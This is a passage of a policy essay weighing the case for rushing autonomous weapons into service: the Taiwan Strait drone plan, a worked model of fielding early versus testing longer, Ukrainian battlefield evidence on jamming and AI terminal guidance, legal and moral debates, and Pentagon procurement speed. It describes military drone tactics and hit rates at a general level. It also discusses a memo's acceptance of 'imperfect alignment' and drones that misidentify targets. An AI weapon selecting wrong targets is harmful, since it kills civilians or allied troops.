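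Thompson (2025), who is skeptical of the 2027 scenario, notes in *Chinese Reluctance to Invade Taiwan and its Policy Implications* that the weather makes April and October the best months for an amphibious landing. If the danger were confined to 2027, a drone delivered that November would be too late.

### Filling the strait with drones

These weapons are meant for a plan called Hellscape, in which thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would attack a Chinese invasion fleet as soon as it set out for Taiwan. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who now leads Indo-Pacific Command, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and make an invading force "utterly miserable for a month" (Taipei Times, 2024). Paparo believes China wants a "short, sharp war" that ends before other countries can respond, according to The Washington Times (2024). The weapons would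 only have to delay the invasion for a month, which would give American and allied forces time to arrive.

Geography helps the defender. The strait is about 170 kilometers wide, and by one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, while the Allies landed more than 156,000 in Normandy on the first day. The same ships would have to cross repeatedly, and each one lost would reduce the number of troops that every later crossing could carry. A defender could therefore do great damage without sinking most of the fleet at once.

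Pettyjohn and Campbell describe an attack in layers. Long-range drones strike from about 80 kilometers offshore and make Chinese ships use up their interceptors. Closer in, sea mines slow the landing craft and force them into narrow channels, where attack drones dive onto the craft. Short-range drones cover the last five kilometers and the beaches.

But Pettyjohn and Campbell designed this for Taiwan's own forces. American troops would need drones with longer range unless they were stationed on the island. Those drones cost more, so there would be fewer of them, which weakens the claim that cheap weapons can fill the gap in time. LUCAS partly solves this, since it flies 2,000 kilometers and costs as much as a car. But Guam, the main American base in the area, is roughly 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan, so the drones would have to launch from ships or, with the ally's consent, from allied territory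 such as Japan.

Autonomous weapons would also have to identify the right ships. China plans to carry some of its troops and supplies in requisitioned civilian vessels. A weapon that attacked only warships would miss these, and one with a broader target list might sink a merchant ship that had not left the strait.

China has had time to prepare. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a US Naval War College study of Chinese military writing, found that Chinese experts recommended laser weapons for ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. In public, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman said that advocates of the plan should "prepare to burn in hell" (Erickson, 2026, in *CMSI Note 24*, a summary of the study). Many of the experts took the plan more seriously and saw large numbers of cheap drones as one key to future war.

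### Field now, or test for another year

Suppose the United States has a fleet of autonomous drones that work, but badly. It can field them now or spend another year testing and improving them. The numbers in this example are invented.

A fully working fleet would be worth 100 if war came. Fielded now, the fleet works at 50. After another year of testing it would work at 80. The chance of war is 5% in the coming year and 20% afterwards. Multiplying the value of the fleet by the chance of needing it gives the following totals:

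| | War in the coming year | War afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait and test** | 0 | 0.20 × 80 = 16 | 16 |
| **Field now, defects persist** | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 0.20 × 50 = 10 | 12.5 |
| **Field now, defects repaired later** | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 0.20 × 80 = 16 | 18.5 |

Fielding early gains 2.5, because a poor fleet is better than none if war comes in the first year. If the defects persist, it also loses 0.20 × 30 = 6, because the troops are still using the poor fleet when war is more likely, so waiting is better by 3.5. If engineers can bring the drones up to 80 after fielding, there is no such loss, and fielding early is better by 2.5.

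So the answer depends on whether engineers can repair the defects later, though partial repair may be enough. If they close a fraction *r* of the gap, early fielding is better whenever 2.5 is greater than 6(1 − *r*), so they must close more than about 58% of it.

Some defects are easy to repair. A software error in a drone's steering may need only an update, which technicians can install on a thousand drones. Fixing a camera that cannot see through sea spray, or a battery that is too small, requires opening up every drone or building new ones. Engineers also have to know about a defect before they can fix it. Combat in Ukraine exposes a drone's weaknesses within days, but engineers learn very little from a drone stored in a container on a Pacific island. If fielding replaces testing, the troops might discover the drone's worst defect on the first day of the war. The row with later repairs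 therefore describes a policy of fielding the drones while continuing to test them.

Doshi and colleagues partly allow for this. They want to scale up proven designs, and combat in the Middle East has presumably exposed some of LUCAS's faults. But a design proven there is less certain to find moving ships in a strait where signals are jammed.

A date such as 2027 favors haste if the danger of war will soon pass after it. If the defects persist, the chance of war in the coming year must be above 12% for early fielding to be worthwhile. But if that chance stays at 5% and the later danger falls to 5% as well, early fielding gains 2.5 and loses only 1.5, so it is worthwhile even with permanent defects. Advocates of urgency may not expect this, but anyone who believes that the danger will keep growing after 2027 has more reason to get the weapon right first, unless repairs are easy.

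Accidents in peacetime change the result again. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California that summer, one autonomous boat stalled and another hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. He was rescued. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error. The maker of the towed boat was producing dozens of its boats a month.

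These accidents happened in tests, so waiting does not prevent all of them. But a test range has safety crews and few bystanders, while a fielded weapon operates near allied ships and fishing boats. In the invented example, if an extra year in the field adds more than 2.5 in expected harm from accidents, waiting is better even when every defect can be repaired. A 5% chance of an accident that does 50 in harm would just cancel the gain. Losing a boat would do far less harm than that. A base closure of the kind Senator Gallego warned about might do that much, if it happened in Japan. The Pentagon could avoid most such accidents by keeping the drones in storage, but it would then learn less about their defects.

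### What happens when the date moves

Critics of the window argument point out that such dates get pushed back. Davidson's six years end in March 2027, while the two years in *Out of Ammo* end in August 2028. If each new warning sets a new date, events can never refute the case for haste. A request for one more year of testing has the same problem, because a cautious official can repeat it every year. Advocates of haste should have to state in advance what intelligence finding about the danger would change their minds, and those who want more testing should have to state what level of performance would be good enough.

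A deadline can also remain in place after the reason for it has weakened. The intelligence agencies found no plan for an invasion in 2027, but budgets and organizations already depend on the year, and the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is still due to reach initial capability in October 2027. Taiwan has the most to lose, yet its legislature approved NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) for uncrewed systems over a longer period of six years, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*. This does not prove that Taiwan expects no war before the six years are up. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe a Taiwanese drone industry with high costs, partly because it has to avoid Chinese parts, and such an industry cannot expand quickly.

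More troubling, a visible rush could bring an attack forward. If Chinese leaders expected the drones to make an invasion much harder in 2028, they would have a reason to invade in 2027. Greggo (2024), in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, raises the related concern that publicizing the plan may weaken the long American practice of not saying whether it would defend the island. However, Wuthnow (2025), in *Taming the Hegemon*, found that Chinese military analysts have assumed for decades that American forces would intervene, so they would learn little about American intentions from a drone program. Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities find the drone plans disquieting but are probably not convinced that the plans have succeeded, in which case they would have little reason to attack before the drones arrive.

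They also have little reason to be deterred by them. The main reply to all these objections is that deterrence requires weapons in place beforehand, because a drone still on order cannot make an invasion look hopeless. The calculation above leaves this out by treating the chance of war as fixed. Suppose a war would be a loss of 1,000 on the same invented scale. Early fielding would then gain 5 if it lowered the chance of war by half a percentage point, twice the 2.5 it gains in the table, and lose 5 if it raised the chance by the same amount. Nobody can measure the effect that precisely, so the choice may depend mostly on a judgment about how Beijing will react. Testing can also help deterrence, since a fleet that has performed well in public trials is more convincing than one known for collisions.

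Advocates also reply that surprise is dangerous. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11* (2025) found that China had become better able to blockade or invade Taiwan "with little advance warning". In the same report, the commission saw no sign of an imminent attack but warned that the United States could no longer assume it would have ample time to prepare, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Davidson had told the senators in 2021 that American forces in war games could not respond in time without enough surveillance to warn them.

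This is a strong reason to have working weapons near Taiwan before a crisis, and it would apply equally in 2027 or 2032. As an argument for autonomous drones, it is stronger for an invasion than for a blockade. An invasion requires a huge fleet, which China would try to disguise but could hardly hide completely, and drones are well suited to attacking it. The shortest warning the commission described, "a matter of hours", was for a blockade. China might begin one by having coast guard ships stop freighters without using force, and a commander who responded by releasing autonomous drones would be the first to fire.

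## The arguments from jamming, speed, numbers and lives

Some advocates of urgency argue from the way armies now fight, rather than from a rival's plans or a date. Jammers cut the link between pilot and drone, some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond, drones outnumber pilots, and soldiers die doing work that a machine could do. Most of the evidence comes from combat in Ukraine, which is more informative than a military parade in Beijing. But much of that evidence concerns weapons that are cheap, uncrewed or able to steer themselves, and a weapon can be all of these without selecting its own targets.

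### Jamming

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. A jammer broadcasts on the same frequencies with enough power to drown them out, and a drone that cannot steer itself then misses or crashes. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 meters around a valuable target, and larger ones that cover wide areas. A pilot may therefore see a tank clearly and lose contact with the drone seconds before impact. Ukrainian jammers also bring down Ukrainian drones, and hills can block the radio link.

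Automatic guidance lets the drone finish its attack on a target the pilot has already selected. If the software locks onto the target before the drone enters the jammed area, losing the link matters much less. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a Ukrainian drone whose software can fly the last 500 meters. The pilot selected a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car.

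CSIS reported that this kind of guidance raised the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs on average five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than two with it. This roughly matches the paper's finding that one or two drones can often replace eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and some of those people sell the software. A hit within a "reasonable radius" counts as a success, though it may not disable a tank. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30–50% of the time by hand, so for them guidance might only double the rate. One pilot who had tested such systems told Euromaidan Press that they were "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Another pilot, quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and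 Hunder, 2025), said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometers away without the software.

Ukraine has adopted the technology quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of that year's total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. In about three months to September 2026, Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, American loitering munitions with a range of over 200 kilometers. A defense source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that most of the Hornet strikes used AI guidance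 and targeting.

Hit rates from 2026 are harder to find. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones. That is a best case, and interceptors attack other drones in the open sky, so it is weak evidence of how often a drone would hit a truck under trees.

Most of these weapons are semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person selects the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target. Ukraine's defense ministry bans fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media. The Hornet is a less certain case because its software can detect targets as well as track them. The same company's Bumblebee drone can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток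 вже неможливо* (2026). As with the Altius, this does not establish that nobody approved the targets.

A Ukrainian drone maker told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters with no link to any operator flew to the front near Bakhmut, set to attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes this as a one-off test. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", a modest result for ten drones. The drone maker is the only source for this account.

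In the other case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts found a minicomputer in the wreckage but no antenna through which an operator could have controlled the drone. They believe that operators programmed it to fly to the station and that its software then looked for something to hit, such as a propane tank. This could mean that a person selected the station as the target and the software chose only the point of impact, or that the software selected the tank as the target. The second reading seems better, because the experts say the code listed kinds of objects to attack.

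In the 2023 Atlantic Council essay *Autonomous Weapons are the Moral Choice*, T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, called full autonomy the "logical conclusion" of the contest between drones and jammers. But armies have also avoided jamming by replacing the radio with a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, unless the cable breaks, as The Kyiv Independent explains. According to a separate Atlantic Council analysis, these drones have a range of over 30 kilometers and helped Russian forces push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. However, they reportedly fail to hit their target as much as 80% of the time, according to Army Technology.

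Jamming is therefore a good reason to field automatic guidance quickly, and Ukraine has done so. It is a reason for lethal autonomous robots only where the link fails before anyone can see the target, the distance is too great for a cable, and the target moves, so nobody can enter its coordinates in advance as they could for a parked aircraft or a bridge. Chinese landing ships in the Taiwan Strait might meet all three conditions.

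### Speed

A missile skimming the waves at 300 meters per second may first appear on a ship's radar about 27 kilometers away, when it comes over the horizon. The crew then has 90 seconds before impact, or 34 seconds if the missile flies at 800 meters per second. If the ship's last line of defense is a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometers, even the slower missile crosses that distance in five seconds. Several missiles may arrive at once, and people can't reliably assess each one and order each shot in that time, which is why warships carry automatic guns such as the Phalanx.

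This argument supports urgency wherever troops lack such defenses, and it is easier to accept because an incoming missile is fast, follows a recognizable path and has nobody aboard. But in 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

Attacks on people rarely impose the same deadline. A soldier in a trench will usually still be there after an operator has spent 20 seconds looking at him. A vehicle is harder to hit because the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, but guidance that follows a selected vehicle solves most of that problem. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) lists the increasing speed of warfare among the pressures toward autonomy, because people may be unable to stay meaningfully involved. This could become true if swarms fought swarms, but the urgent need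 would then be for weapons that shoot down drones, as with General Caine's warning.

Even against drones, a person can often still decide whether to attack. The Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2, flies at about 185 kilometers per hour, so it takes over three minutes to cover ten kilometers. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor destroyed a Shahed in an engagement that was 95% automated and took one click from an operator. The interceptor's maker went from prototype to combat in less than a year. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November.

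An operator's click may involve little judgment. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "nonsensical" because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, removing the click would sacrifice little judgment but also save very little time, so the case for removing it would have to depend on jamming or on the number of drones.

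### Numbers and cost

If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many at once as it has pilots on duty. Ukraine had trained 10,000 pilots by late 2023, according to Hammes. Working in three shifts, they could keep about 3,300 drones in the air, however many the factories built. Hammes argues that autonomy is the only practical way to use many thousands of drones at once.

Automatic guidance over the last 500 meters hardly changes how many drones one operator can handle, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. Letting the drone fly itself to the area helps far more. Suppose the flight takes 30 minutes and an operator needs one minute to look at the picture and approve a target. If the drones arrive one after another, one operator can handle 30 of them and still select every target. Easier controls also let more people become operators,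 since CSIS found that soldiers could learn some automated systems in as little as 30 minutes.

That arrangement fails if the drones all arrive together or if jamming blocks the images. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest when combined with the argument from jamming, for a mass attack on a force that controls the radio spectrum.

Advocates also point to cost. Robotics Press' *Conflict Assessment* (2026) prices a PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor missile, at $4 million and a Shahed-type drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so the interceptor costs 80 to 200 times as much as its target. A hundred drones at $35,000 each would cost $3.5 million, and firing one interceptor at each would cost $400 million.

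The ratio somewhat exaggerates the defender's problem, because a $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station worth hundreds of millions. The more serious problem is that the defender runs out of missiles, as the war with Iran showed.

Defenders can also use cheaper interceptors. If an interceptor costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, destroying a drone costs *c*/*s* on average. At a 50% success rate, the defender spends less than the attacker on each $35,000 drone if an interceptor costs under $17,500. Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for nearly 30% of aerial kills, according to UNITED24 Media. Russia is responding with faster, jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of these by September 2026, and that President Zelenskyy said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12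 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

Yet the basic Shahed only flies to preset coordinates. Its cost advantage comes from its cheap engine and airframe, not from any ability to choose targets. The figures therefore support buying cheap drones and interceptors soon much more than they support autonomous attack.

Using more drones also multiplies mistakes. If 10,000 drones each select a target and 1% of them choose wrongly, there are 100 wrongful attacks. Pilots make mistakes too, but these vary from pilot to pilot, whereas a flaw in shared software might make every drone mistake the same kind of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher at the same time.

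### The duty to protect troops

Hammes turns these military arguments into a moral one. He argues that a government that sends citizens to war owes them the means to win it. He expects future battles to involve thousands of drones under heavy jamming, where only autonomous weapons will work well. In his view, an army without them will lose many more soldiers, fail to protect civilians and perhaps lose the war. He concludes that democracies must develop and field such weapons and, if necessary, use them. Hammes criticized Directive 3000.09 for never mentioning this duty and for setting up an approval process that he expected to be slow.

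Hammes limits his argument to a major conventional war, which is narrower than his title suggests. During the long American campaign of drone strikes against individuals, analysts had days or weeks to study each target and officers usually consulted lawyers. He accepts that refusing to use autonomous weapons was right then and would be right again under those conditions.

The duty is most pressing for a country already at war. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its military's central aim for new technology is to take people out of direct combat. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, according to CSIS. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, hopes to send humanoid robots to the front within six months and to mount an attack with no infantry in about a year, according to Livingstone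 (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*.

But people operated the robots at Lyptsi by remote control. An infantryman who stays out of a minefield is equally safe whether a distant operator or software controls the machine that crosses it. Autonomy saves more lives than remote control only where remote control fails, or where it forces operators to work so close to the front that the enemy can find them. Hammes's argument therefore has the same limits as the argument from jamming.

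When the United States is at peace, a month's delay can lead to soldiers' deaths only if war begins before the weapon is ready. The moral duty to develop it quickly therefore depends on how likely an early war is and whether the weapon works. The military also owes it to its troops not to give them a drone that mistakes their own trucks for the enemy's.

Some writers also expect autonomous weapons to spare soldiers moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame. Alexander, an American naval officer, doubts it, because an operator might feel responsible for what a machine does, just as a company commander can feel responsible for what a Marine does out of sight. Alexander's argument is theoretical, with no data from people who have used such weapons, so it's too early to say whether the weapons would reduce moral injury.

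### Could a machine obey the laws of war better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is more concerned with civilians. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier who sees a figure reach into a coat may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait. It also feels no anger or wish for revenge, as a soldier might after a friend's death. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block attacks that broke rules written in advance.

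He had reason to think that human soldiers set a low standard. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about a tenth of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replies that the laws of war require human judgment. The rule of *distinction* forbids attacks directed at civilians and at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Applying it often means reading a person's intentions from their face, tone of voice or gestures. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The advantage of destroying a tank, for example, depends on whether it is retreating or about to break through, and no programmer can foresee every such situation. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have done,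 and Human Rights Watch doubts that software can meet it.

AI has improved greatly since 2016, so the claim that machines could *never* do this looks weaker now. But an attack drone carries only a small, cheap computer. One Ukrainian guidance kit that CSIS describes can recognize infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. These categories are based on appearance, so they don't distinguish a minivan carrying ammunition from one carrying a family. The founder of the company whose drone NPR saw describes his products as "just sort of calculators".

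A defender can reply that a commander need not rely on the machine for such judgments. If scouts have established that a stretch of the front contains only enemy troops, the commander can release drones there for 20 minutes and confine them to that area. That would greatly reduce the danger to civilians, though the drones might still attack a soldier trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch answers that armies do not limit weapons to such narrow uses. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, used to argue that armies could lawfully drop them in an empty desert. Armies later used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

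The deaths in Zaporizhzhia don't clearly support either side's argument. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target. The software steered badly, but people had sent the drone to a gas station in a city. Even a machine that feels no anger will carry out an angry commander's plan. The restraint Arkin wants also doesn't require autonomy. Engineers could put his governor on a remotely piloted drone, where it would block some of the pilot's worst shots and never start an attack.

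Arkin also compares machines with soldiers, and his argument succeeds only if the machines do better in the conditions where they will fight. Until tests show this, his argument justifies funding research but not fielding the machines. Arkin reached a similar conclusion in 2013, when he opposed a ban but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

### Who answers for a mistake

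Human Rights Watch also warns of a gap in accountability. Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a school bus. The drone cannot commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. Its commander did not order the attack, and the law holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The programmer did not intend the attack either. Victims could try to sue, but American law largely protects the government and its weapons contractors.

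Hammes replies that nothing important has changed. Investigators will still look at the person who activated the weapon and the officer who gave the order. Commanders are responsible for what their forces do, and operators are responsible for how they use their weapons.

He is right about reckless or deliberate misuse. An officer who releases anti-vehicle drones over a busy road can foresee what will happen. His reply is weaker when the weapon fails in a way that nobody could have predicted. Ordinary missiles also fail unpredictably, and courts do not usually treat a fault such as a broken fin as a war crime, but a weapon that selects its own targets can go wrong in more ways.

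How much a commander can foresee depends largely on what testing has revealed. An officer who knows that a drone confuses buses with troop carriers is responsible for using it near a school. If the military fielded the drone before testing it around buses, the officer can say that nobody knew about the problem, and responsibility shifts toward the officials who approved it. Hammes's reply is therefore most convincing for weapons that have gone through the kind of slow review he complained about.

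## How a deadline is supposed to make procurement work

Hammes complained about one slow review, but William Greenwalt, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, thinks the whole American system for buying weapons is slow and that a fixed delivery date can help fix it. He and Dan Patt set out this theory in 2021 in the Hudson Institute's *Competing in Time*, which measured how long weapons took to go from first idea to first fielding. New ships and aircraft typically took about five years before the 1960s, while new weapons now take more than ten.

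Greenwalt and Patt mainly blame the budget process that Robert McNamara introduced as defense secretary in 1961, which makes officials predict years ahead what they will need. Greenwalt (2021), in an article also called *Competing in Time*, wrote that it now takes seven years just to decide to start a new program. The F-35 fighter then took another 21 years to reach initial operational capability, when the first units can use a weapon in combat.

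A deadline is supposed to help by ruling out choices that would take too long. A buyer with two years cannot wait for a sensor that exists only in a laboratory, so it buys one already on sale. It also has to refuse a new requirement that would mean a year of redesign. Without a deadline, each delay looks reasonable by itself, because another feature might improve the weapon or another study might prevent a mistake.

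### Where the years go

Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD’s Replicator Program*, applied the theory to the drone program that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced that August. She promised to field thousands of attritable autonomous weapons within 18 to 24 months. Greenwalt told a House subcommittee how long the usual steps take once a technology is mature:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
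| Agreeing on the requirement | 2–3 years |
| Getting the money into a budget | 3 years |
| Choosing a company and signing the contract | almost 2 years |
| Building a production line | 18–24 months |

If a weapon must arrive in 24 months and the production line takes at least 18, officials have at most six months for everything else. Greenwalt accepts this limit and wants the first three steps, which can now take up to eight years, to take a few months. Most of the time saved would come from making decisions faster, which is more plausible than inventing things faster.

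Analysts disagree about how much slower the system has become. Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, studied about 100 large American weapon projects and found that the median development time had stayed at roughly eight years since the late 1980s. Only the most expensive programs were taking longer. But Tate usually started counting around Milestone B, so his figures omit most of the years spent deciding, which Greenwalt complains about. They also omit canceled programs, many of which would have been slow.

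The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported a higher figure in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an average of over 12 years for major programs. This is compatible with Tate's finding that typical programs had not slowed down, because a few very slow programs raise an average much more than a median.

A program's measured development time can more than double depending on the starting point. Acquisition Talk's *How to rejuvenate speed in the aerospace and defense sector* (2022) notes that the F-18 fighter took five years to enter service counting from its first flight, eight from the start of the program, and 11 from the prototype on which it was based. A program can also look fast if its delays come after the chosen end point. According to Acquisition Talk's *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development*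 (2021), the F-111 reached initial operational capability in about six years, in 1967, but needed several more years of repairs before it was fully operational. Development times from the 1950s are also hard to compare with modern ones because the aircraft were much simpler and crashed far more often.

### What gives way when the date cannot

Suppose an office has promised 1,000 autonomous boats in two years and finds halfway through that the boats will be six months late. It could lower the requirements, perhaps by accepting a shorter range so that it can use an engine already on sale. It could deliver 600 boats on time and the rest later. It could pay for overtime or a second production line. It could shorten the tests, or hold them while the factory is already building boats. Or it could ask someone to postpone or waive a review.

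An office under deadline pressure has a motive to cut testing, even though Greenwalt mainly wants it to cut requirements and paperwork. Skipped tests are harder to see than lower requirements, smaller quantities or higher prices. A commander will notice that the boats cannot reach the strait, and Congress will notice the bill, but people outside the program may not learn that it dropped a rough-water test until a boat fails in those conditions.

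Public promises make this worse by fixing more than the date. Hicks promised a date, a quantity in the thousands and no new money, which left only requirements, testing and review to adjust. Greenwalt also worried that, without new money, an armed service might offer Replicator a complicated project that was years from ready and hold back a finished one for fear of losing its budget to somebody else's drones.

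Greenwalt wanted testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, because he expected most of these weapons to depend on software that engineers would keep changing. The main question would be whether the troops using a weapon found it more useful than what they had before. That is a sensible test for a reconnaissance drone but a weaker safeguard for a weapon that selects targets, because its operators may never see the targets it wrongly attacked.

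There is also evidence that a date alone does not make anyone realistic. In a 2001 defense law, Congress set goals of making a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. The military met neither goal. Greenwalt blames the Pentagon's culture, but a goal nine or 14 years away also gives nobody a reason to choose existing technology. Tate describes an Army program, the Ground Combat Vehicle, whose managers received a delivery date before anyone had chosen a design concept. The Army never built the vehicle. More generally, he found that the programs with the most optimistic schedules slipped the most.

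### The faster legal routes

Congress and the Pentagon have created several ways around the usual system, and each avoids a different part of it.

An *urgent operational need* is a commander's request for equipment that troops lack and could need to survive or complete a mission. Officials are supposed to settle such requests within days, weeks or months. The money usually comes from emergency war funding or other programs. This route therefore skips most of the ordinary requirements process and the wait for the next budget, and it suits equipment that already exists.

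The *middle tier of acquisition* is for weapons that officials expect to prototype or field within five years. It skips the usual joint requirements process and many of the formal decision points that larger programs must pass, but the department's testing policy still applies.

An *other transaction agreement* is a contract exempt from most federal procurement rules, so a company avoids much of the paperwork that keeps commercial firms away from the Pentagon. If the company won the first agreement in a competition and its prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production without another competition. The agreement speeds up contracting, but it does not provide funding or establish that the weapon works.

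A program can combine these routes, but none of them by itself exempts an autonomous weapon from the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Approval of an urgent operational need does not waive that review.

The middle tier is a good test of Greenwalt's theory because it has a five-year limit, which was supposed to make buyers choose technology that was ready. The results are poor. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, according to GAO. Some have ended without producing anything that troops could use. No rule clearly required buyers to choose mature technology. GAO recommended such a rule in July 2026, and the Pentagon agreed.

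Greenwalt told Congress that officials had undermined the middle tier by reimposing the old processes, so he could reply that it was never fairly tested. The reimposed processes may explain why programs were slow, but not why so many of them started with technology that was not ready.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum, issued on January 9, made speed a principle for the whole department. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Much of the memorandum concerns office software and planning tools, but one of its seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, has combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth also named autonomy as a field that must "push the pace".

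Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what its makers and users intend. If he meant that, he was telling officials to accept systems that sometimes do something else. He may have meant only that offices should act before they all agree with one another. The first meaning seems more natural in a document about AI, but the memorandum doesn't rule out the second.

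Hegseth compared the two risks without estimating either. An estimate would have to weigh the harm from a month's delay against the harm that another month's work on the system would prevent, and the answer would differ from one system to another. It is hard to justify a single rule for both a chatbot, which may waste an hour of a clerk's time if it misquotes a regulation, and a drone, which could kill hundreds of people if it mistakes a ferry for a landing ship.

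Hegseth also ordered a "wartime approach to blockers". He told officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this means removing whatever gets in the way of testing, which could involve giving testers more staff and test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the obstacles. An official could therefore cite the order to justify either skipping a test or funding a new test range.

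A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules the department made for itself. Directive 3000.09 is one of these, but Hegseth did not mention it and it has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could set aside the senior review it requires. If Congress made the review a legal requirement, as the Senate committee's draft bill would, the board could not waive it. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

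One reasonable defense of the memorandum is that it states priorities, and a secretary who waited for a calculation about every system would never issue one. Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious. If a weapon fails, investigators will identify who approved it, but nobody will be blamed by name when soldiers die for lack of one that was still being studied. An order to accept more risk could correct this bias. Slow programs do not reliably produce good weapons, either. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the most expensive programs since 1990 have wasted billions of dollars and often failed to deliver anything usable.

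Hegseth told officials to accept that delay always does the greater harm, but this defense shows only that they should take the harm of delay into account.

### When speed becomes the score

Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy their systems and complete each cycle of work. The department will rank a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact". A primary criterion in future purchases of commercial AI models will be whether the supplier can get its latest model to troops within 30 days of public release.

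According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Speed is especially likely to displace other measures because it is easy to report. An office knows each month how many drones it has delivered, but it needs trials to find out how many would hit the right target under jamming, and it may not know for certain until there is a war.

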